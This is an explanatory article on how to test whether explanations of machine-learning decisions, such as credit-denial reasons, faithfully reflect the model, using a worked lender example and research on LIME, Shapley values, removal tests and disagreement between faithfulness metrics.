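# How to check whether AI explanations are faithful and whether compliance documents are true

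## What makes an explanation faithful rather than merely convincing?

Banks, courts and employers use machine-learning models to score people on things such as how likely a borrower is to default or a defendant is to miss a court date. The model takes in a list of facts about a person, called features, and outputs a number or a decision. Many such models are too complex for anyone to find the reasons for a decision by inspecting them, so researchers have devised methods that work out an explanation afterwards. Language models can also write explanations of their own. US law requires a lender that turns an applicant down to send an adverse action notice listing its "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that those reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

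A post-hoc explanation is one that the model or a separate method produces after the decision. It may describe what the output depended on, or it may be a rationalisation, which gives acceptable reasons that did not produce the decision.

Suppose a lender's model adds 3 points to an applicant's risk score for a missed payment, 2 for living in a flagged postcode and 1 for high card use, and the lender denies anyone who scores above 3. An applicant to whom all three apply scores 6 and is denied. The notice gives two reasons, the missed payment and the high card use. Both are true, and together they add 4 points, enough for a denial on their own. Most people would accept that notice. But it leaves out the postcode, which added twice as many points as the card use. Race is a sensitive feature, one on which a decision may not lawfully or properly depend. If people of one race mostly live in the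 flagged postcodes, then postcode is a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a sensitive one, in this case race. The notice would then omit the reason the applicant most needed to see.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, and later work has mostly kept the distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process or, in terms easier to test, what the output depended on. The lender's notice is plausible but not very faithful.

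It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that is trained on explanations written by people and then comments on another model's decisions. Its output will resemble what people write, but nothing in its training ties that text to the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge reads it beside a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's reasoning.

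An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The paper's explanation method showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with atheism, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed evidence that the classifier would not work outside its test set.

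Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlights that look more sensible go with correct answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer.

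Training a model to give more convincing explanations has the same problem. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of clothes with a planted shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that often appeared with a particular label. Some of their objectives trained the explanations to focus on the garment. These raised the plausibility score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points, and faithfulness did not reliably improve.

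Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much unfaithfulness is too much. In the lender's notice, the shortfall is 2 points out of 6, and those 2 points are the ones that matter legally.

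### Kinds of explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality, besides being faithful and being convincing, and compares several forms of explanation that make different claims about a model. The table below shows the main forms for the refused applicant. Its last two rows assume that a language model does the scoring.

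| Kind | What the reader gets | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each feature's contribution | Missed payment 3, postcode 2, card use 1 |
| Rationale | The features that mattered, without numbers | Missed payment and postcode |
| Counterfactual | A changed input and its output | Without the missed payment the score is 3, and the lender approves |
| Surrogate model | A simpler model that imitates the first | "Deny if there is a missed payment and high card use" |
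| Self-explanation | The language model's own account of its answer | A paragraph on why it denied the loan |
| Chain of thought | Reasoning text written before the answer | A page of working that ends in "deny" |

The counterfactual in the table is true, but it too omits the postcode. If only the postcode were removed, this applicant would have 4 points and still be refused. A neighbour with a missed payment and ordinary card use would drop from 5 points to 3 and get the loan.

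The surrogate is the one to be wary of. It disagrees with the lender's model only about people like that neighbour, whom the model denies and the surrogate approves. If they make up 2% of applicants, the surrogate matches the model 98% of the time while leaving out the postcode completely. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) did almost exactly this with US bail data, building a classifier that used race and gender and a surrogate that left both out but agreed with it on 98.2% of cases. The surrogate could do this because other features, such as zip code, let a model reconstruct the missing ones. They then asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the classifier itself said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the surrogate. Another surrogate matched the classifier about as well but included race and gender,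 and only 10% of those who saw it trusted the model. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large.

### How LIME and Shapley values work

Two methods of feature attribution come up constantly. The first is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts. It starts from the input x that needs explaining, makes many altered copies by switching features off at random, and runs the model f on every copy z. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, to those outputs, with more weight on copies close to x. The chosen g is the one that minimises

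L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²  and  π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance, σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on how many features g may use. For the lender, every copy's score is the sum of the remaining features, so g recovers the weights 3, 2 and 1 exactly. With a cap of two features, g keeps the missed payment and the postcode, which is not the pair in the notice.

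Most models are not plain sums, so for them LIME's explanation holds only near x. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is strongly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned them into a general tool called SHAP. The players are the features, and the value of feature i is

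φ(i) = (1 / M!) × Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The sum runs over all M! orders in which the M features can be added. S is the set of features added before i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. So φ(i) is the change in output from adding feature i, averaged over all orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division satisfies all three of these conditions: the values add up to the output, an absent feature has a value of zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

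An applicant with none of the three marks against them scores 0. In whatever order the marks are added, the missed payment adds 3, the postcode 2 and the card use 1, so the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1, and they sum to 6.

The order in which the marks are added starts to matter when we explain the denial instead of the score. Let v be 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval. The lender denies only people with a missed payment and at least one of the other two marks. Adding the missed payment changes the decision to a denial in four of the six orders, while adding the postcode or the card use does so in one order each. The values are therefore 2/3 for the missed payment and 1/6 each for the postcode and the card use. The postcode's value was double the card use's when we explained the score, but the two are equal when we explain the denial, even though the person and the model are the same.

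The ranking of reasons also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. If the model simply adds up weighted features, comparing an applicant with the average applicant scores each feature as its weight times its difference from the average. Suppose 20% of this lender's applicants have missed a payment, 80% live in flagged postcodes and 10% have high card use. Then the missed payment gets 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, the card use 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and the postcode 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The postcode now ranks last, so the notice appears to list the top two reasons accurately, even though the model hasn't changed.

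Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method," and they want every study to report its reference point and how it defines an absent feature. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the versions of the Shapley value in use give such different results that the proof of its uniqueness loses its meaning.

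### Inputs that no real person could have

A model needs a value for every feature, so a method that treats a feature as "absent" has to replace its value. Such methods usually draw the replacement from other people's records without regard to the remaining features. This can produce an applicant who has no credit cards but has used 90% of the limit on them. The training data contained no one like that, so the model's output is extrapolation and reveals little about how it treats real applicants. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) plotted LIME's altered inputs beside the records of Florida defendants they came from, and the two sets looked very different.

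*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measured how much spliced inputs distort Shapley values, using synthetic data with a known right answer. Each record had 20 features that normally moved together, but in the outliers the first five broke the pattern. The model detected the outliers perfectly, but Shapley values from spliced inputs failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds when it had more.

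The alternative is to fill the gaps only with values that are plausible given the remaining features, which produces conditional Shapley values. This keeps the inputs realistic, but features that the model never uses can receive credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found that body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not include it, because it is correlated with features that the model did include. They argue that the choice of method depends on the purpose. The ordinary method is more useful to a refused borrower, because in their test on loan data, applicants who changed the features it ranked highest cut their predicted risk far more than those who followed the conditional ranking.

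If a lender's model doesn't take race as an input, the ordinary Shapley value for race is zero, however closely postcode tracks race. An auditor looking for discrimination may therefore want conditional Shapley values, which can expose the link. Frye and colleagues retrained an income model to suppress its dependence on sex, and the new version made the same predictions as the old on 98.5% of the data. The ordinary value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values were similar for both versions.

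Clearer explanations are not always more realistic. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that treats each absent feature as independent of the rest, which makes the inputs even less realistic.

### What a checker can see

How thoroughly an auditor can test an explanation depends on their access to the system. An auditor here is anyone who checks the claims of a provider, the company that develops a system and is responsible for its compliance. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the provider's own test results.

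The lender's model has three yes-or-no features, so there are only eight possible applicants. An auditor who tries all eight can recover the whole formula from the scores, but cannot tell from the decisions alone that the postcode weighs more than the card use, because both features affect the decisions in the same way. With thirty such features there are over a billion possible applicants, too many to test them all. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests can find a failure but, without further assumptions, cannot rule one out. With white-box access, an auditor could see in the lender's formula that the postcode is worth 2 points, but a neural network's weights aren't labelled this way, and the tools for interpreting them are still imperfect.

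Outsiders mostly get the weaker kind of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the external regulator as its standard example of a black-box investigator, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what access outsiders get to the most advanced systems.

The EU AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a technical file, meant to show that the system meets the law's requirements. Like the lender's notice, the file is written by the party that wants approval, and it can read well and still leave out the postcode. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it, and the same applies to a check on a technical file.

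## How can a feature explanation be tested against the model?

A checker can test an explanation that names features by removing features from the input and seeing how the model's output changes. If the missed payment and the card use drove the lender's decision, removing them from the application should lower the score a lot, and removing everything else should lower it only a little. Most tests of faithfulness are versions of this idea. They need only black-box access, but the tester has to decide what "removing" a feature means. For the lender, the obvious choice is to set the feature to zero, which turns an applicant with a missed payment into one without. There are other choices, and much of the dispute over these tests is about them.

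### Removing the named features, or keeping only those

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores that are still in common use for text. Let m(x) be the model's output for an input x, r the features that the explanation names, and x∖r the input without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the named features lowers the output, and low sufficiency, because those features alone nearly reproduce it. DeYoung and colleagues used the probability of the predicted answer as m, but the lender's risk score works just as well.

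The refused applicant scores 6, and the notice lists the missed payment and the card use. Without those two, only the postcode's 2 points remain, so comprehensiveness is 6 − 2 = 4. With only those two, the score is 4, so sufficiency is 6 − 4 = 2. A notice that listed the missed payment and the postcode would do better on both tests, with comprehensiveness of 6 − 1 = 5 and sufficiency of 6 − 5 = 1, so using the tests, we can detect that the original notice omitted the postcode.

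They catch it only because the tester can see scores. A tester who sees only decisions can count a denial as 1 and an approval as 0. Without the missed payment and the card use, the applicant has 2 points and gets the loan, so comprehensiveness is 1. With only those two, the applicant has 4 points and is denied, so sufficiency is 0. Those are the best possible values, and the notice that names the postcode gets the same ones. An outsider could therefore run both tests correctly and find nothing wrong with the lender's notice.

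Longer explanations also score better automatically. Naming all three features gives a perfect 6 and 0, so a fair comparison needs explanations of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues dealt with this by ranking the words in a text, removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and averaging the drops in the model's confidence. They did the same with random rankings as a baseline. On a dataset of factual claims, removing the words that LIME ranked highest cut confidence by 0.212 on average, compared with 0.034 for random words. Ranking words by attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much it draws on each word, gave an average drop of only 0.037.

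*ERASER* also contains passages that people marked as supporting each answer, so DeYoung and colleagues could measure plausibility on the same examples. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention matched the human markings better on five of them. Someone who chose between the two methods by how plausible their explanations looked would often have picked the less faithful one.

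A low sufficiency score can mislead if the model leans towards an answer whatever it reads. Say it gives an answer a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.8 on the named words and 0.7 on a blank page. Sufficiency is 0.1, which looks excellent, but the blank page gets 0.2. Zhao and Aletras, in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), use a correction that Carton and colleagues proposed:

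normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀), where S = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r))

and S₀ is the value of S for the blank page. Here that gives (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a blank page.

Zhao and Aletras also proposed "soft" versions of both scores, which disturb each word according to its importance instead of deleting some words entirely. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes the soft versions as more robust, and divides every score by the score of a random explanation, so anything above 1 is better than chance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, still uses both older versions.

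### Deletion and insertion curves

Explanations for images usually rank thousands of pixels, and Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE* that these be removed gradually. The tester sets the most important batch of pixels to zero, records the model's probability for its original answer, and repeats this with the next batch until the image is blank. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve. A low area is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a high area is good.

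If an explanation ranks the lender's features as missed payment, postcode, card use, deleting them in that order takes the score from 6 to 3 to 1 to 0. The area under this curve is 2.33 when the fraction of features removed runs from 0 to 1. Ranking card use before postcode gives scores of 6, 3, 2 and 0 and an area of 2.67, which is worse. The first ranking also does better on insertion, with an area of 3.67 compared with 3.33 for the second. Both curves depend only on the order of the features, so an attribution of 300, 2 and 1 would do as well as the correct 3, 2 and 1.

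Petsiuk and colleagues used the curves to assess their own attribution method, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the model confident. On ImageNet, a standard photo collection, the method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. But part of such a lead can come from how the map looks. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favours maps with sharp peaks while insertion favours maps that spread importance widely, and attributes the method's strong insertion results to this.

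Researchers still use tests of this kind. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and sets them to zero one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. The score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, the paper's own method scored 0.382 and an attention-based method scored 0.269.

### Infidelity

When an explanation gives numbers, a tester can check the numbers as well as the order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast of how the output will change. If φ is the list of attributions and I is the amount subtracted from each feature, then

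infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ].

The first term is the change the attributions predict, the second is the change that actually happens, and E is the average over the removals the tester chooses. A lower value means the predicted changes are closer to the actual ones.

The attribution 3, 2, 1 predicts the lender's model perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. An attribution of 3, 0, 1 would mean that the postcode has no effect. When the tester removes only the postcode, this attribution predicts no change, but the score falls by 2, so the squared error is 4. Removing only the missed payment or only the card use produces no error. Averaged over the three single removals, the infidelity is 4/3.

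A tester who never changes the postcode would find no error. Removing all three features together is not much better, because any three numbers that add up to 6 would pass, including 5, 0, 1. Sarpong and Commey list this check, whether the attributions sum to the total change in output, among the faithfulness measures in use, but note that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially. Shapley values are one such method, so a provider who reports that its SHAP values add up to the score has given very little evidence that they are faithful.

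Yeh and colleagues proved that the best attribution depends on how the tester removes or alters features. If the tester changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the best attribution is the gradient, meaning the slope of the output with respect to each feature. If the tester removes random groups of features with a particular set of probabilities, it is the Shapley value. In experiments that removed square patches from small photographs, an attribution optimised for square patches had a lower infidelity (2.27) than SHAP (5.78). When Yeh and colleagues instead removed features the way SHAP does, SHAP scored best.

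Researchers also tried a case with a known answer. Each image had a picture of a bird or a frog on one side and a caption on the other, and they trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the model was using. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three others, which is about chance. But the experiment removed the left or right half of the image, and those halves were the two possible answers. An auditor who already suspects that a model uses the postcode can likewise test that directly, but one with no suspicions has to choose what to remove without that help.

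Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so none of these scores can replace the others.

### Randomising the model's weights

A tester with white-box access can change the model instead of the input. If the lender's weights of 3, 2 and 1 became 0, 5 and 1, a notice based on the model would have to change too. If the notice still listed the missed payment and the card use, it could not have come from the weights.

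Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on image classifiers. A saliency map is an attribution shown as an image with the important pixels highlighted. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about what the labels mean, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

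Plain gradients and GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's last layers, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained model. People had found these maps convincing because they outlined the object in the picture.

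Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the attributions had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original was about zero. Yeh and colleagues found a similar difference when they randomised only the last layer of a network. For gradients, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.17 when the signs were kept and 0.57 when they were ignored. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on whether the tester keeps the signs.

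Later work made the verdicts less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how the tester draws the random weights. It suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change because of the noise rather than because it had reflected what the network learned.

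Passing the test proves only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. A method that always named the two smallest weights in the lender's model would pass, because its answer would change whenever the weights did.

### Retraining without the important features

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) questioned whether deletion tests measure lost information. A network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly got only 0.5% right after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a flat average colour. But new networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage got 63.53% right. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen images like these.

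Their remedy was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image and blanked out the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They then trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in accuracy meant the method had done better at finding the informative pixels. They tried 18 methods on three sets of photographs.

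Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than picking pixels at random, and often did worse. The same three had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random picking. Both compute attributions for many noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance.

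Retraining produces a new model, so the test no longer concerns the original one. Suppose the lender's records also contain each applicant's bank branch, which is a good guide to postcode. If the lender retrains without the postcode, the new model can learn to use the branch instead. Its accuracy barely changes, so the postcode looks unimportant, although the model that refused the applicant gave it 2 points. Hooker and colleagues recognise that features can be redundant and answer that accuracy will drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone. That is reasonable for comparing attribution methods across a whole dataset, but the refused applicant wants to know about the old model. An outside auditor would also need the training data to retrain the model.

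*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) reports a different weakness. Blurring a finished saliency map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though the blur takes no account of the model and so cannot add information about it. The cause seems to be the shape of the removed area. When half the pixels in bird photographs were removed without using the model to choose them, retrained networks classified 71% of the photographs correctly if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% if they formed a single randomly placed rectangle.

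The blurriness of a method's maps closely predicted its ROAR result, accounting for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy. This casts some doubt on the results of the two top-scoring methods in the original study, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that they tended to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues would keep using ROAR, but they advise against ranking methods by it alone and want studies to report how blurry the maps are. Their evidence comes from images, and they say text may behave differently.

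### The objection to unrealistic inputs

Hooker and colleagues worried that a tester can't separate the effect of lost information from the effect of strange inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal made a deeper objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). A network's response to inputs unlike its training data depends on accidents such as its random initial weights, and people who read an explanation don't expect it to depend on such accidents. Picard, Boissin and colleagues summarise this objection in *Back to the Baseline* (2025).

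If the lender trains its model twice on the same records from different starting weights, the two versions could agree on every real applicant but disagree about an impossible one, such as a heavy card user with no credit cards. An explanation might then pass a removal test on one version and fail it on the other, even though no real borrower would be treated differently. A dishonest provider could also exploit such inputs.

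This objection doesn't apply to the three-feature model, because any combination of its marks could belong to a real person. But the test result still depends on the choice of replacement value. For example, the tester could replace a feature with its average among all applicants instead of with zero. Based on the earlier figures, the averages are 20% for missed payments, 80% for flagged postcodes and 10% for high card use.

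| Reasons named | Replacement | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and card use | Zero | 4 | 2 |
| Missed payment and postcode | Zero | 5 | 1 |
| Missed payment and card use | Average applicant | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Missed payment and postcode | Average applicant | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The lender's notice now scores better on both tests. Most applicants live in flagged postcodes, so replacing this applicant's postcode with the average one has little effect on the model's output. A lender could use the average applicant both to produce its explanations and to test them, and truthfully report that they passed.

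Picard and colleagues found the same dependence on a much larger scale. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, varying the replacement for deleted pixels, and how the methods ranked on the deletion test changed with the replacement. They also proved that the problem occurs even in a model that just adds up weighted features. For example, a model might give 3 points for each missed payment and 1 point for each recent credit application. For a person with two missed payments and ten applications, setting the features to zero changes the score by 6 and 10 points respectively, so the applications matter more. Adding random noise that averages half a unit changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 points, so the missed payments matter more.

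Insertion rankings were steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't find that reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from the early steps, when the image was still mostly filler and unlike anything in the training data, so the stable ranking mainly reflected how the network handles such images. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the real photograph, which is also why *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion.

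### Proposed remedies

Testers can avoid retraining by filling the gaps more carefully. Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias") in 2022, after showing that the shape of a gap can reveal the answer. If a tester blanks out a bird exactly, a retrained network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped hole. ROAD estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, adds some noise and skips the retraining. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision systems for vehicles, chose ROAD because it needs less computation than ROAR and, according to the paper, avoids the shift to unfamiliar inputs. However, Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, so ROAD offers no more protection against this effect than ROAR does.

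Generative models can produce far more realistic replacements, but these can make a correct explanation fail the test. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow. When the tester deletes it, the generative model uses the rest of the winter scene to fill the gap with more snow, and the classifier's answer doesn't change. The same thing would happen with a lender's model if software filled in a missing postcode from other features that predict it well. The software would put back much the same postcode, so the test would show no effect in the cases where the auditor most needs to see one.

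*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input instead of filling in a hole, and compares the effect with that of deleting the same amount at random. This comparison takes little work and is worth including in any removal test, since it shows how much of the drop comes from damage alone. Song and colleagues' rectangles suggest that the random deletions should match the tested removal in shape as well as in amount.

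Picard and colleagues propose a replacement tailored to each model. They search for an image that brings the network's activity just before its final layer to zero, so that the image contains as little evidence as possible for any answer. In their tests, this image removed more information than the usual fillers and stayed closer to the training data. But the image differs greatly between networks, the search may not find the best one, and the method requires white-box access.

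No replacement has become standard, and *What Helps—and What Hurts* still set patches to zero in March 2026. For a scoring model like the lender's, an auditor can avoid most unrealistic inputs by changing one feature at a time, and only to values found among real applicants with otherwise similar records. The more predictable the postcode is from the rest of the record, the harder this becomes, because fewer similar applicants have a different postcode.

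## When faithfulness tests disagree, which one should decide?

The lender's notice scores lower on faithfulness than the one that names the postcode when a tester replaces features with zero, but higher when the tester replaces them with the average applicant's values. Neither replacement is a mistake, so the result depends on the tester's choice. Such disagreements are common, both between methods for producing explanations and between tests of how faithful those explanations are.

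### Explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when the methods named different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. They didn't count differences in the numbers, because LIME and SHAP values are on different scales. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

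Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. Suppose we explain the lender's score with Shapley values twice, first using zero as the reference and then using the average applicant. The two explanations have only the missed payment in common among their top two features, and both rank it first, so both measures equal 1/2 even though the method, model and applicant are the same.

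The researchers then compared six methods on real data. They trained a neural network on the records of 4,937 US defendants, with seven features each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings ran in opposite directions for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, perhaps because its 20 features can be ordered in more ways than seven can. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked regions very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods' rankings of individual pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

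In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better, which amounts to choosing by plausibility. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% resolve disagreements in their own work by arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them, but that is 12 of only 14 people.

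A newer survey suggests that little has changed. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Just over half had picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29% had picked one because it had rigorous research behind it. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem for 44%, and 24% had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it.

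### The tests disagree too

Scoring competing explanations with a faithfulness test and keeping the winner works only if the tests agree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked this on a network that sorted 10,000 small photographs. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model. When they removed the most important pixels first, either SHAP or a gradient method scored best, depending on whether they replaced the pixels with random colours or the average colour. When they removed the least important pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector was among the best.

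Each test also ranked the methods differently from one photograph to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this consistency on a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every photograph and 0 means random rankings. No test scored above 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The method that scores best on average over thousands of images may therefore not give the best explanation of a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network, and they stress that their results show what can go wrong, not how often it does.

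Faithfulness tests also disagree on tabular data, which is closer to credit scoring. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the US bank Capital One ranked explanations on five datasets and found little consensus among the tests. The tests for explanations that language models write disagree as well. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), two such tests gave opposite verdicts on 48% of explanations in one dataset, averaged over four models, which is about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

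### Different questions or bad measurement?

Shanklin and colleagues think much of this disagreement is legitimate. They split a test into three parts: the comparisons it makes, the score it gives each one, and the rule for combining the scores. In symbols,

Faith(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν,

where e is the explanation, ν determines which comparisons ω the tester makes, ℓ scores each of them and A combines the scores. They rewrote eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Here are five of the eight:

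| Test | Comparisons | Score for each | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | How far the output falls | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | How little the output falls | None needed |
| Removal curve | The input as the top features go, step by step | How far the output falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
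| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random groups of features replaced | The predicted change paired with the actual one | Correlation |

The scheme covers only tests that change the input, so it leaves out retraining and randomised weights.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, and that tests differ because each completes it differently. The differences could instead come from rival ideas of what faithfulness is, but all eight tests check an explanation against the model's outputs, so they share a standard. The tests could also be imperfect measures of the same quantity, but each computes exactly the quantity it defines, so the differences aren't errors.

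The main reason for the incompleteness is that an explanation can be read as more than one claim. Suppose the lender's notice listed only the missed payment. If that means the denial depended on the missed payment, the notice is right, because without the missed payment the applicant has 3 points and gets the loan. If it means the missed payment was enough for a denial, the notice is wrong, because 3 points alone would not have led to a denial. The right reading depends on what people use the notice for.

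A survey of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences fits this account. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who used a language model to conduct the survey, found that 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% contained a formal definition of what explainability should achieve.

But some tests measure faithfulness badly, and Barr and colleagues have the clearest evidence. They started with a model whose weights they knew and gave every record its correct explanation. Then they shuffled the explanations among a growing share of the records. This makes the explanations less faithful by any definition, so a working test should give them steadily lower scores.

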